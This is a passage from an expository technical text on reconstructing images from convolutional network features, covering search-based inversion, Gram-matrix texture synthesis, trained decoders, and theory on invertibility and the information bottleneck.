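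The effect of the prior is easiest to see at the logits. Reducing the smoothness weight from 50 to 0.5 lowers the error in matching the features from 8.5% to 5.3%, but the reconstruction looks much worse to a person. With a considerably weaker penalty, Mahendran and Vedaldi obtained very accurate matches that hardly resembled natural images, with random fine-grained patterns obscuring anything recognisable.

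This happens because the matching term changes the image only in ways that change the features. The search begins with random noise, and the matching term doesn't remove whatever part of that noise has no effect on the logits. Fine patterns that do affect the logits can also combine to produce the right scores without forming an object. The smoothness penalty suppresses both. Mahendran and Vedaldi took the result to confirm that convolutional networks have strong "non-natural confounders", meaning unnatural images that the network can barely distinguish from the original.

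The reconstructions with flamingos therefore show which smooth images have the right logits. It would be a mistake to read every detail of these images as a record of the photograph, and just as mistaken to conclude from the unpenalised results that the logits contain no information about it.

### Restarts, larger networks and a test with people

The 2016 article extended the method and checked several of its assumptions. In it, Mahendran and Vedaldi state an aim that is easy to miss in the earlier paper. To study invariance, they would rather find a different picture with the same features than recover one that looks like the original, so they measure error in feature space.

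They made two changes to the prior. They supplemented the range penalty with a hard limit that no pixel can exceed. They also shifted the image by a small random amount before each step of the search, a technique called jitter that they took from Google's "inceptionism" experiments. Jitter makes the candidate match the target at several slightly different alignments, which counteracts the coarse sampling in the early layers. It generally gives crisper pictures.

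A difference between two reconstructions is evidence of an invariance only if both match the target features well. To check the matches, Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed each of 24 photographs from 24 random starts. The standard deviation of the errors within each set of 24 was about 0.02 or less, except under the strongest prior, so for most layers the varied pictures match about equally well. The check is less reassuring for the deepest layers, which use the strongest prior.

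As a second check, they passed the reconstructions through the network to see whether it gave them the same labels as the original photographs. With a suitable prior, the labels agreed in more than 80% of cases for most layers. Even some very odd-looking reconstructions got the same label as the original. The remaining feature error is therefore usually too small to change the label, but the test is lenient, since all pictures of flamingos could share a label.

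Thirteen people unfamiliar with the research then compared reconstructions of 25 photographs. Each time, they saw two versions from the same layer, made with different strengths of prior, and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. They always favoured at least some regularisation, and for very deep layers they clearly favoured a strong prior. The study confirms that the prior makes the pictures more readable, but it did not test whether what people saw in them was true of the original.

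The article also covers two newer networks, VGG-M and VGG-VD-16. VGG-VD-16 has 13 convolutional layers to AlexNet's five, with kernels only three pixels wide, and it loses detail more gradually than AlexNet. Reconstructions from its last three convolutional layers resembled those from AlexNet's fifth, but preserved fine details such as a fox's eyes and nose more accurately.

Multiple reconstructions from VGG-VD-16 show that deeper features constrain the image less. Four reconstructions of a spoonbill from a late convolutional layer differed in the position of the bird's legs. Four reconstructions of an abstract painting had the right texture, but their corners, edges and coloured patches were in different places. Reconstructions from FC7 again contained several copies of an animal or its parts. Sizes also changed, with a monkey's eye about 20% larger than in the photograph and the painting's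 patches about 70% larger.

Repeated objects still appear in searches on more recent networks. In *Hypersolid*, Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo (2026) inverted two versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. Features from the version trained with DINO, an established method that teaches a network to respond consistently to different crops of a picture, gave collage-like images with a boat in the sky and extra cats. The version trained with their own method gave a single boat in the sea, but changed its shape and added a red funnel. They caution that they looked at only a few images. If the difference holds for more images, repetition depends on how a network was trained, not only on searching with gradients.

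### Content, texture and the loss of layout

The pictures reconstructed from FC7 preserve the arrangement of the parts only loosely, because AlexNet loses some of that information. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, deliberately removed the arrangement to generate new samples of a texture, such as pebbles, from one example. A texture looks much the same everywhere, so its description should not depend on where each pebble lies.

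They used VGG-19, a 19-layer relative of VGG-VD-16, and replaced the features of a layer with their correlations. Let F_ik be the value of feature map i at position k. The Gram matrix of the layer has the entries

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk.

Each entry in the Gram matrix comes from multiplying the values of two maps at every position and adding up the products. For example, the maps (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 3, 1, 0) give 5 and 10 when each is paired with itself, and 2 when they are paired with each other. Rearranging the positions in both maps the same way, to (2, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 3, 0), leaves all three entries unchanged. Reversing only the second of the original maps changes the entry for the pair to 6. The Gram matrix therefore records which features occur together at the same position, and how strongly, but not where.

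Gatys and colleagues then started from white noise and searched for an image with the same Gram matrices as the example. When they matched all layers up to the fourth pooling layer, the new textures were almost indistinguishable from the originals. When they used an ordinary photograph as the example, the new image kept its local structures but scrambled its overall layout. Adding deeper layers made the intact regions larger. Deeper features cover larger patches of the image, so matching them preserves the arrangement within those patches, though not the patches' positions.

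The scrambling occurs because each entry in a Gram matrix is a sum over all positions, which discards the layout. A shortage of numbers can't be the reason, since the matrices up to the fourth pooling layer contain about 852,000 values, several times as many as a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

The new images still retained some information about position. A yellow box near the bottom left corner of the source textures reappeared near the same corner in the new images. Gatys and colleagues found that some feature maps respond only along the borders of the image, probably because the network surrounds its inputs with zeros. Summing over positions doesn't remove this information, because a response in one of these maps already indicates a location near the border.

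To see how much the layout matters for recognition, they trained a linear classifier to identify the object in a photograph from the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer. The correct label was among its top five guesses 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the complete network. Knowing where the deep features occurred therefore added less than one percentage point. This is consistent with the extra flamingos, since the fully connected layers could discard the layout with almost no loss of accuracy. But each feature in that pooling layer already covers a large part of the image, so the classifier may still have relied on the arrangement of parts within an object.

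Gatys and colleagues also reported that texture generation failed when they gave VGG-19 random weights, and concluded that trained filters were crucial. However, *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) reports high-quality textures from a single convolutional layer with random filters, provided the layer has many feature maps. Much of the method's success, and the scrambling, seems to come from the Gram matrix rather than from anything a network learns about objects.

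The method did worse on very regular structures such as brick walls, where the relation between distant parts matters. *Dynamic Texture Synthesis by Incorporating Long-range Spatial and Temporal Correlations* (2021) traces this kind of failure to averaging over positions. It replaces the Gram matrix with a shifted version that multiplies features at one position by features some distance away, which restores part of the missing layout.

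Later in 2015 the same group combined both kinds of matching in one search. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, took a photograph of the riverfront in Tübingen and redrew it in the manner of paintings such as van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The search minimises

α × (content error) + β × (style error).

The content error is half the squared distance between the candidate's features and the photograph's at one fairly deep convolutional layer. The style error compares the candidate's Gram matrices with the painting's at five layers. (This β is a weight, unrelated to the exponent in total variation.) In the result, the houses and the river stay in place, while the colours and local patterns come from the painting.

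Gatys and colleagues also inverted the layers of VGG-19 one at a time. Reconstructions from the first three of the five layers they tested were almost perfect. Those from the other two lost the exact pixels but kept the objects and their arrangement. The convolutional features determine this arrangement but their Gram matrices do not, so a convolutional layer must encode the layout in the positions of its features. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions suggest that the network itself loses the layout later, in the fully connected layers, which have no spatial grid.

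Gatys and colleagues replaced the trained network's max-pooling with average pooling because it gave slightly more appealing results. The pair (3, 1) then yields 2 instead of 3, so the features they inverted differ from the ones that VGG-19 learned to use. This slightly complicates using the pictures as evidence about the trained network. Gatys and colleagues also acknowledge that content and style are not completely separable. Usually no image matches both targets perfectly, and the weights α and β determine which one the image matches more closely.

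Mahendran and Vedaldi interpret style transfer as feature inversion with an unusual image prior. The painting replaces a smoothness penalty as the source of assumptions about colour and fine detail. They suggest using this to study invariance, because different paintings could produce images that look very unlike each other but share the same deep features.

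## Training a second network to decode the features, 2015–2016

Search-based inversion is slow because every picture needs its own search, which takes about six seconds on a graphics processor. Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced these searches with a decoder, trained once in advance on photographs paired with their features. The trained decoder turns a new set of features into a picture in about five milliseconds. They trained one decoder for each of AlexNet's eight layers on the ImageNet training photographs, and tested the decoders on photographs from the separate validation set.

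A decoder turns a small array of numbers into a large one. The decoder for the logits starts with three fully connected layers and arranges the 4,096 outputs of the last one as a 4 × 4 grid with 256 channels. Five up-convolutional layers then each double the width and height of the grid. An up-convolutional layer first replaces every value with a 2 × 2 block that has the value in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. It then applies an ordinary convolution, which spreads the values into the gaps. The result is a colour image 128 pixels wide, which Dosovitskiy and Brox enlarge to the size of the original before measuring the error.

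AlexNet's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the decoder's weights w, to minimise

Σ ‖xᵢ − f(φᵢ, w)‖²,

where xᵢ is a training photograph, φᵢ its features and f the decoder. This sum contains no term for whether the reconstruction has the right features. It also doesn't involve the derivatives of the representation, so the method works on descriptors that have none.

### Why squared error produces an average

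Two photographs with the same features give the decoder the same input, so it has to return the same answer for both. Call that answer c, and let m be the average of all the natural images that could have produced the features, weighted by their probability. Then

E‖x − c‖² = E‖x − m‖² + ‖m − c‖²,

where E stands for the weighted average over those images. (Expanding the square also produces a cross term, which is zero because deviations from an average cancel out.) The first term on the right is the spread of the images around their average, and the decoder's answer can't change it. The second is zero when c = m. Training on squared error therefore pushes the decoder towards m, which Dosovitskiy and Brox call the expected preimage.

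In the earlier max-pooling example, the features kept only the maximum of the first pair, 3. In whole numbers, the original pair could be (3, 0), (3, 1), (3, 2), (3, 3), (2, 3), (1, 3) or (0, 3). If all seven are equally likely, each number in the pair averages (3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0)/7, or about 2.14.

| Decoder's answer | Its maximum | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (2.14, 2.14) | 2.14 | 2.53 |
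| (3, 2) | 3 | 3.29 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 4.00 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 7.86 |

The answer with the lowest error is the only one in the table that isn't a preimage. A decoder that returned (3, 2) would match the features exactly, but further training would move its output towards (2.14, 2.14).

This averaging blurs the image. Suppose a row of pixels changes abruptly from black (0) to white (100) and, given the features, the change is equally likely to be at any of five neighbouring places. The average row is then 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100. With more possible places the ramp would be longer, and with only one the edge would stay sharp. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore treat the amount of blur as a measure of the layer's invariance.

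Blur can also come from a decoder that is too small or has trained too briefly, and it then overstates what the features have lost. A sharp reconstruction can understate the loss, because the average includes only natural images. If two details nearly always occur together in photographs and the features record only one of them, the decoder can still reproduce both sharply.

### Colour and position in the last layers

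Reconstructions from AlexNet's convolutional layers looked very similar to the photographs and lost fine detail gradually from layer to layer. The quality dropped visibly between CONV5 and FC6. Even the blurry reconstructions from FC7 and the logits had the right colours and showed large objects in roughly the right places. Dosovitskiy and Brox concluded that deep features are much less invariant to colour and pose than one might expect.

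They reported that the image-space error roughly doubled from CONV5 to FC6. A year later, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) listed the errors of the 2015 decoders as 35% at CONV5, 51% at FC6, 56% at FC7 and 58% at the logits. By these figures, the error rises by a little under half from CONV5 to FC6, still far more than at the next two layers.

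An error of 100% corresponds to picking another test photograph at random, which makes 58% look better than it is. The squared distance between two random photographs is, on average, twice the squared distance from one photograph to the average photograph. A decoder that always returned the average photograph, whatever the features, would therefore have an error of about 71%. Decoding from the logits clearly improves on that, but most of the pixel-level variation between photographs remains unexplained.

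### An apple in three colours

A decoder could reproduce an object's colour correctly even if the features didn't encode it, by using the typical colour for that kind of object. An experiment with an apple makes this explanation less likely. Dosovitskiy and Brox took a photograph of a red apple and changed its hue to make a green and a blue version. AlexNet classified the red apple as a pomegranate with 93% confidence, the green one as a Granny Smith apple with 99%, and the blue one as a croquet ball with 96%. The decoder for the logits reproduced the colours accurately, including the blue, which it would have been unlikely to produce from the apple's shape alone.

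The colour might still have come from the predicted class, since Granny Smith apples are green. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore also decoded two altered versions of each set of logits, one with all but the five highest scores set to zero and one with only the five highest set to zero. The quality of the reconstruction depended mostly on the 995 lower scores and little on the top five. More examples in their supplement gave the same result.

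The top five scores are only five numbers, so it makes sense that they contain little of the picture. The other probabilities are surprisingly small. For the blue apple, the 999 classes other than croquet ball share 4%, or about 0.004% each on average. Rounding the probabilities to the nearest whole per cent would set nearly all of them to zero. Dosovitskiy and Brox connect the result to "dark knowledge", a term that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean used for the information in the probabilities a network gives to classes it doesn't predict.

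The test with only the top five scores is harder to interpret than the one without them. The decoder's training data included no logits with 995 zeros, so some of the damage to the picture may come from the unfamiliar input. This doesn't weaken the main finding, because the decoder still worked when the top five scores were missing.

### Which units are active in FC6

The 4,096 features in FC6 are never negative, because they have passed through a ReLU. Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced all the non-zero ones with a single positive value, chosen to keep the length of the vector the same. For example, (0, 3, 4, 0) has length 5 and becomes (0, 3.54, 3.54, 0). This hardly changed the reconstructions from FC6 and changed those from FC7 only slightly more. Nearly all the information that the decoder could recover from FC6 was therefore in the pattern of active and inactive units, which fits in 4,096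 bits, or 512 bytes.

Setting a random half of the features to zero damaged the reconstructions more than making all the active features equal. This was unexpected, because AlexNet had been trained with dropout, which disrupts features in the same way, in layers FC6 and FC7. But when Dosovitskiy and Brox removed the weakest half and made the remaining active features equal, the error in these two layers rose only slightly. They suggest that the size of a feature may indicate how important it is, even though its exact value adds little to the reconstruction.

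A 2018 survey by Qin, Yu and colleagues, *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, takes these results as support for compressing networks by storing numbers less precisely and removing weak features. Reconstruction alone can't justify this compression, because a network could lose accuracy even if the decoded pictures stayed the same. Dosovitskiy and Brox do mention earlier evidence that on-off features also work well for classification.

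### Letting the encoder change too

Pictures from the fully connected layers could be blurry because these layers have few numbers in which to store an image, or because AlexNet's training didn't reward them for storing it. To separate these causes, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders, networks that encode an image and then reconstruct it. The autoencoders had the same architecture as AlexNet plus the decoder, but training could also change the weights in the AlexNet part. The features were therefore the same size as before but were trained only for reconstruction.

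The autoencoder could reproduce the image almost perfectly from CONV5. Its reconstructions from the fully connected layers were still blurred, though far less than those decoded from the original AlexNet. Dosovitskiy and Brox treat the difference between the two networks' reconstructions as an estimate of the image information that AlexNet loses because of its training objective.

The estimate is probably too high. In an autoencoder, training adapts the features to the decoder, whereas AlexNet's features may contain details in a form that a decoder of this size can't extract. The gap would then include those details as well as the ones AlexNet has lost.

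The autoencoders provide evidence that the decoder matters. Their error was quite high at CONV1 and lowest at CONV4. Yet CONV4 can't contain more information about the image than CONV1, and a decoder for CONV1 could in principle do just as well by computing the intermediate layers itself. Dosovitskiy and Brox explain that the first layer loses much detail by moving its kernels four pixels at a time and then pooling, so the decoder blurs the image slightly instead of filling in the missing detail. A deeper network can learn a better image prior and make up for some of the loss.

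The autoencoders were also very sensitive to changes in their features. From this, Dosovitskiy and Brox infer that the on-off code in FC6 appears only when a network trains for classification with dropout. The comparison doesn't show how much the classification objective and dropout each contribute.

### Why the search gets the colours wrong

Mahendran and Vedaldi's searches had produced extra flamingos and large green areas from the same layers. Dosovitskiy and Brox compared the search's reconstructions with the decoder's for the same photographs, and noted that the search's pictures were sharper but completely lost colour and position when made from the higher layers. The decoder's results suggested that the deep features keep colour and position, although the search had seemed to show that they discard them.

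In their 2016 paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox explain that the two methods approximate different inverses. A right inverse R turns features into an image that has those features:

Φ(R(φ)) ≈ φ.

A left inverse L recovers the original image from its features:

L(Φ(x)) ≈ x.

The search looks for a right inverse, and in the pooling example any of the seven pairs that pool to 3 is a perfect one. The decoder approximates a left inverse, which would have to return the original pair. No perfect left inverse exists here, because one answer can't equal seven different originals, and the best compromise is their average, (2.14, 2.14).

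The 2016 paper measures both kinds of error for several methods. Each pair in the table gives the image-space error first, then the feature-space error. The third row is for a larger decoder than the 2015 one, and the last row is for a later method described below.

| Method | CONV5 | FC6 | FC7 | FC8 (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 71% / 19% | 80% / 19% | 82% / 16% | 84% / 9% |
| Decoder, 2015 | 35% / – | 51% / – | 56% / – | 58% / – |
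| Larger decoder, pixel error only | – | 46% / 79% | – | – |
| Decoder with three losses, 2016 | 43% / 37% | 55% / 48% | 61% / 45% | 63% / 29% |

The larger decoder had the lowest image-space error at FC6, but the AlexNet features of its pictures were 79% as far from the target features as those of a random photograph. By contrast, the search had a feature-space error of only 19% at FC6, but its image-space error was 80%, worse than the roughly 71% that the average photograph would give.

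One likely reason the search can miss a colour that the features contain is that the colour has only a faint effect on them. If changing an object from red to green moved the logits by 2% of the typical distance between photographs, a search that stops with an error of 9% could return either colour. A decoder trained on more than a million photographs could learn to detect the shift, as long as it reliably accompanies the change in colour. The apple experiment fits this explanation, because most of the recoverable information was in very small probabilities.

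The search can return any sufficiently smooth image that matches the features, including ones that no camera would produce, whereas the decoder averages over images like those in its training set. Most real photographs with nearly the same logits may have similar colours, even if many unnatural images with other colours match those logits equally well.

The decoder gives stronger evidence than the search that deep features contain information about colour and position. It reproduced colours and rough positions in photographs it had not been trained on, which would be impossible if the features gave no clue to them. The search gives better evidence of how much the network responds to these properties. An image can have the wrong colours and extra birds and still have nearly the same features as the original. Deep features can therefore contain information about colour and position while being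 nearly invariant to them.

### Colours from greyscale descriptors

Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained decoders for the hand-designed descriptors HOG, SIFT and local binary patterns (LBP). LBP compares each pixel with its eight neighbours, records which are brighter, and counts how often each pattern occurs in a cell. Its features have no useful derivatives, so a gradient search can't invert them directly. For one example image, the SIFT decoder received about 3,000 descriptors, along with their positions, sizes and orientations. It had to rotate, scale and join them into a single picture, and the result looked natural and only slightly blurry.

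On HOG, the image-space errors were 0.61 for HOGgles, 0.63 for the search and 0.24 for the decoder. The search had a much lower feature-space error than HOGgles, but its images were no closer to the original pixels. One probable reason is that HOG discards absolute brightness, so an image can have the right descriptor but the wrong brightness throughout. Dosovitskiy and Brox acknowledge that the decoder's lower error is unsurprising, because they trained it to minimise image-space error directly. Its errors were 0.28 for SIFT and 0.38 for LBP.

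The decoders also produced colour pictures, even though Dosovitskiy and Brox had converted the photographs to greyscale before computing the descriptors. All the colour came from training, as it did in the colour pictures from HOGgles. The decoders often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly. They left some areas grey, such as people in one example, and sometimes produced the wrong colour. Grey is to be expected from an average, since clothes of many different colours average to something close to grey.

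The decoders for the three descriptors usually produced similar colours, including in one case where the colours were wrong. All three had trained on the same kind of photographs, so the similarity reflects those photographs and doesn't confirm that a colour is correct.

Two photographs with the same greyscale version have identical HOG descriptors, so the HOG decoder must give both the same colours. But when Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the apple's hue, the reconstruction from AlexNet's logits changed with it, which shows that the logits retain some information about colour. Changing one property of the input and checking whether the reconstruction changes too is a better test of whether features retain that property than judging whether a single reconstruction looks right.

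They did a similar test for brightness. The HOG decoder reproduced dark regions as dark, although HOG's normalisation should remove absolute brightness. A small constant in the normalisation might have preserved some of it, but multiplying the input's brightness by 10 or by 0.1 hardly changed the reconstruction, so the decoder wasn't relying on this. They suggest that it adds up gradients across the picture to infer which areas are lighter than others, and also uses the content of the scene. The gradients would be real information in the descriptor, since edges that all get brighter towards the right imply a brighter right-hand side. The overall brightness must come from the training photographs, because it hardly depends on the brightness of the input.

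Dosovitskiy and Brox tested their AlexNet decoders on random features, drawing each one independently from its usual range of values. Random CONV5 features produced something like abstract art, but random features for the fully connected layers gave somewhat realistic pictures. Some of the realism in any picture decoded from these layers must therefore come from the decoder.

### Sharper pictures in 2016

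Training on pixel error favours blur even when blur makes the picture worse. In the preprint of their 2016 paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox give the example of a pattern of black and white stripes. A reconstruction with perfect stripes shifted by the width of one stripe gets every pixel wrong, while a plain grey rectangle has half the error.

Their new decoders minimised a weighted sum of three losses:

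L = λ_feat L_feat + λ_adv L_adv + λ_img L_img.

L_img is the squared pixel error, as before, with a small weight to keep training stable. L_feat is the squared distance between the features of the reconstruction and those of the original, computed by a fixed network called the comparator, usually AlexNet up to CONV5. Small shifts change these features less than they change the pixels, so L_feat penalises a slightly misplaced texture less than a missing one.

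The adversarial loss, L_adv, comes from a third network, the discriminator, which trains alongside the decoder to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs. If the discriminator gives a reconstruction probability D of being real, the loss is −log D. This is about 0.1 when D is 0.9 and 2.3 when D is 0.1, so the decoder lowers its loss by making pictures that the discriminator rates as likely to be real. The method follows the generative adversarial networks of Goodfellow and colleagues, and it replaces the hand-written penalties of Mahendran and Vedaldi with a learned image prior.

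Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted FC6 with different combinations of losses to find out what each contributed. Pixel error alone again gave blurry pictures. Pixel error and the feature loss gave very noisy pictures, as the search had done with a weak smoothness penalty. Pixel error and the adversarial loss gave sharp pictures that did not show the objects in the photographs. Any natural-looking image that roughly fitted the blurry prediction would satisfy both losses.

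With all three losses, reconstructions from CONV5 were nearly perfect. Those from the fully connected layers were sharp and preserved the colours and positions of large objects. For some landscapes and simple objects, even reconstructions from the logits were close to the original. At FC6, using all three losses instead of pixel error alone reduced the feature-space error from 79% to 48% but raised the image-space error from 46% to 55%.

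Dosovitskiy and Brox also applied the decoder repeatedly, computing the features of each reconstruction and decoding them again. The pictures began to change significantly only after four to eight rounds. Pictures from a decoder trained only on pixel error quickly drifted from the original, as expected from that decoder's high feature-space error.

The sharpness makes the pictures less useful as evidence about what a layer keeps. In a blurred reconstruction, an uncertain edge looks uncertain. The adversarial loss discourages blur, so the new decoder has to draw a sharp edge even when its position is uncertain. In the pooling example, it might return the plausible pair (3, 1). The features determine the 3 but not its position, and the 1 is a guess, yet both numbers look equally definite. Similarly, a reader who sees a sharp petal or window frame in a picture from FC6 cannot tell whether the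 features specified it.

The comparator adds another complication, because the decoder isn't penalised for errors that the comparator doesn't detect. In the preprint, Dosovitskiy and Brox show this with an autoencoder trained on small images. When they used a comparator trained to be invariant to changes in colour, the reconstructions didn't preserve the exact colours. With AlexNet as the comparator, the reconstructions lost fine details, such as flower petals and the sails of a ship. Someone who saw only the reconstructions might blame the encoded features for losses caused by the comparator.

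Using AlexNet's CONV5 to train a decoder for AlexNet is also somewhat circular. The training objective directly rewards matching AlexNet's features, which partly explains the lower feature-space error. As a check, Dosovitskiy and Brox tried a comparator with the same architecture that had been trained on video without labels. With this comparator, the errors at FC6 were 51% in image space and 57% in feature space. The reconstructions still kept the main features of the photographs, so the results don't depend entirely on using AlexNet as the comparator.

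Later evidence supports measuring similarity with deep features. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) compared distances between deep features with a large set of human judgements about which images look alike. The distances matched these judgements much better than the standard measures did, across several architectures and kinds of training. This is a good reason to use them when the reconstruction should look like the original, but two images can look alike to a person and still differ in the details that an inversion is supposed to recover.

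Generating many reconstructions from the same features could expose the guesses, because the guessed details would vary. Dosovitskiy and Brox considered adding random noise to the decoder's input to do this, but explained that it doesn't work. The training data contains only one photograph for each set of features, and no part of the loss requires different outputs for different noise, so the decoder can ignore the noise. They left the problem open. The 2016 decoder gave one sharp picture for each set of features, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi could get a different preimage by restarting their search.

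## Whether recognising objects requires discarding detail, 2014–2019

Reconstructions from AlexNet become less faithful in the deeper layers, although those layers are the most useful for naming the object. The network may recognise objects because it discards everything else, or pooling and small layers may cause the loss without helping recognition. Some researchers tried to work out when a layer must lose information, and others built a classifier that loses none until its last step.

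### Undoing ReLU and pooling

Bruna, Szlam and LeCun (2013), in *Signal Recovery from Pooling Representations*, studied when a set of filters followed by ReLU, pooling or both gives every input different features. The answer depends mainly on redundancy, meaning how many filters there are for each input value. (In a convolutional layer, each kernel counts as a separate filter at every position.)

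Suppose the input is two numbers, a and b, and three filters compute a, b and −a − b. After ReLU, the input (−3, −1) gives 0, 0, 4, and so does (−2, −2). Only one output is nonzero, which isn't enough to determine two numbers. If the filters instead compute a, −a, b and −b, the input (−3, −1) gives 0, 3, 0, 1, and both numbers are easy to recover.

For an input to be recoverable from a ReLU layer, the filters that respond to it must be enough to determine it. Reversing the input's sign switches those filters off and the others on, so each group must be sufficient on its own. A ReLU layer with its thresholds at zero therefore needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs.

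Redundancy can also compensate for pooling. Suppose a and b are not negative, and three pools give max(a, b) = 3, max(a, 2b) = 3 and max(a + b, 2b) = 4. The second output means that 2b is at most 3, so b cannot be 3 and a must be. The third output must then be a + b, so b is 1. Together the three outputs determine a and b, although no pool records which of its two values was larger. Bruna and colleagues prove that 4N max-pools of random filters almost surely determine an input of N numbers, apart from its overall sign, which is lost because their pools take absolute values. The theorem does not cover ReLU.

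AlexNet's first layer has far fewer pools than the theorem requires. Its input has 154,587 numbers, so it would need 618,348 pools, but it has 69,984. If we ignore its learned thresholds, it also falls slightly short of the ReLU condition, with 290,400 outputs before pooling instead of 309,174. The layer must discard something, because no continuous function can map 154,587 freely varying numbers to 69,984 without giving some different inputs the same output. Failing the two conditions would not prove this by itself, because they are only sufficient conditions.

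The pixels of a photograph don't vary freely, however, and knowing what the inputs look like reduces the number of pools needed. Bruna and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, each reduced to 100 numbers. They used pools that take the square root of the sum of squares, and the theorem requires 199 of these. When they started the search from an estimate based on similar training digits, they recovered the digits exactly from 130 pools. A standard method without training examples scored 0.48 from the same number of pools, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Bruna and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems barely take the distribution of the data into account.

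They also measure how stable the inverse is, using the largest constant A for which

A ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖

for every pair of inputs. If A is 0.001, two images can be 1,000 units apart while their features are only 1 unit apart. Such a layer is invertible in theory, but a small error in the features could ruin the reconstruction. With random filters, the size of the pools doesn't affect whether an inverse exists, but it does affect its stability.

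### Random weights and sparse codes

Arora, Liang and Ma (2015), in *Why are deep nets reversible*, start from the hypothesis that the weights of trained networks, taken together, behave like random numbers. To run a fully connected layer backwards, they multiply its features by the same weights, apply ReLU and set a random subset of the results to zero. They prove that running the layer forwards again approximately restores the features.

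The reason is easiest to see without the ReLU and the zeros. Going down to the lower layer and back up multiplies each feature by a sum of squared weights, one for each lower unit. The squares are all positive, so they add up. The other features interfere by adding products of unrelated weights, but these are as often negative as positive and mostly cancel out. With 10,000 lower units and 100 features that are each 0 or 1, the sum of squares for an active feature is about 10,000, and the interference is at most about 1,000. A slightly negative threshold followed by ReLU then removes the interference in features that should be zero.

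The proof assumes independent Gaussian weights and a small number of active features, none of them much larger than the rest. It also requires more active units in the lower layer than in the upper one. It covers one or two fully connected layers, and three under stricter conditions. Experiments supported the result for up to six layers. Arora and colleagues checked the weights of AlexNet's second fully connected layer and found that they fit a Gaussian distribution and have other bulk properties of a random matrix. They left convolutional layers for future work.

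Arora and colleagues' result concerns a right inverse, which finds some input with the required features. They explicitly don't try to reconstruct the original input, so the proof doesn't show that deep features determine a photograph. The proof also applies to untrained networks, which can't recognise anything, so this kind of reversibility doesn't explain recognition.

Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*, do try to recover the layer's actual input. They use compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that recovers signals from limited measurements by assuming that the signals are sparse. In their model, the input x is a sum of a few filter patterns, x = Wᵀz, where W holds the layer's filters and most entries of the code z are zero. Each block of z has at most one non-zero entry, much as max-pooling keeps one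 value per window. The filters must also nearly preserve the length of every such code:

(1 − δ) ‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wᵀz‖² ≤ (1 + δ) ‖z‖².

The forward pass through the layer is then one step of a standard algorithm for recovering z, and multiplying the result by Wᵀ approximately restores x. Gilbert and colleagues prove a limit on the error that depends on two values of δ, one for single codes and one for sums of two codes. If both values are 0.05, the error is at most 28% of the length of x. If both are 0.2, the limit is 153%, which is useless because a blank image has an error of 100%.

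Random filters satisfy the condition with high probability if they are large enough. The trained filters of a 16-layer VGG network fit the theory less well because they resemble each other too much. In one late layer, the greatest overlap between two filters was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for random filters. Still, when Gilbert and colleagues fitted sparse codes to the real features entering that layer, the filters preserved the codes' lengths to within about 5%.

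The reconstructions are less encouraging. Gilbert and colleagues rebuilt the network's pooled features at four depths using the trained filters, and the errors were between 90% and 105% of the features' length. Returning all zeros would give an error of 100%. The pictures decoded from these features looked reasonable, but the decoder also used the positions of the maxima in the pooling windows, as Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional network did. The decoder produced rough shapes even from random features. At the deepest of the four layers, its image error was 0.38 with the rebuilt features and 0.44 with random ones. The theory may describe part of what a single layer does, but it hasn't explained why reconstruction from a whole trained network works.

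### Does training compress the input?

In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that an ideal representation keeps the information that predicts the label and as little else about the input as possible. They called this the information bottleneck principle. It relies on mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), claimed that ordinary training produces such a representation. According to *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021), they trained a simple network and estimated, after each pass through the data, how much information each layer held about the input and the label. Both quantities rose at first, but in a second phase the information about the input fell, although nothing in the training explicitly encouraged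 this. They took this compression to be why networks generalise to new examples.

Their network used tanh, a function that flattens out near −1 and 1. Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that this flattening caused the apparent compression. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) recounts that Saxe's group repeated the experiment with ReLU and the compression phase did not occur.

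The estimates came from sorting each unit's values into bins and treating values in the same bin as equal. Suppose two images give a unit the inputs 0.5 and 0.8. Tanh turns these into 0.46 and 0.66, which fall into different bins if the bins are 0.1 wide. If the weights grow tenfold during training, the inputs become 5 and 8, and tanh turns both into more than 0.999. The images now share a bin, so the estimate falls. ReLU would return 5 and 8, which stay in separate bins. According to *Adversarial Information Bottleneck* (2021), Saxe and colleagues traced the compression to saturated units like this one.

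Mutual information is also a problematic measure here because a trained network normally computes its features without any randomness. If there are 4,096 equally likely images and each has different features, the features identify the image, so the mutual information is 12 bits. It stays at 12 bits however close together the features move, and falls only if two images come to have exactly the same features. If the images vary continuously, it is typically infinite. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) therefore calls the true values vacuous in deterministic networks. Binning the features or adding noise gives a finite number that can change during training, but that number depends on the bin width or the amount of noise.

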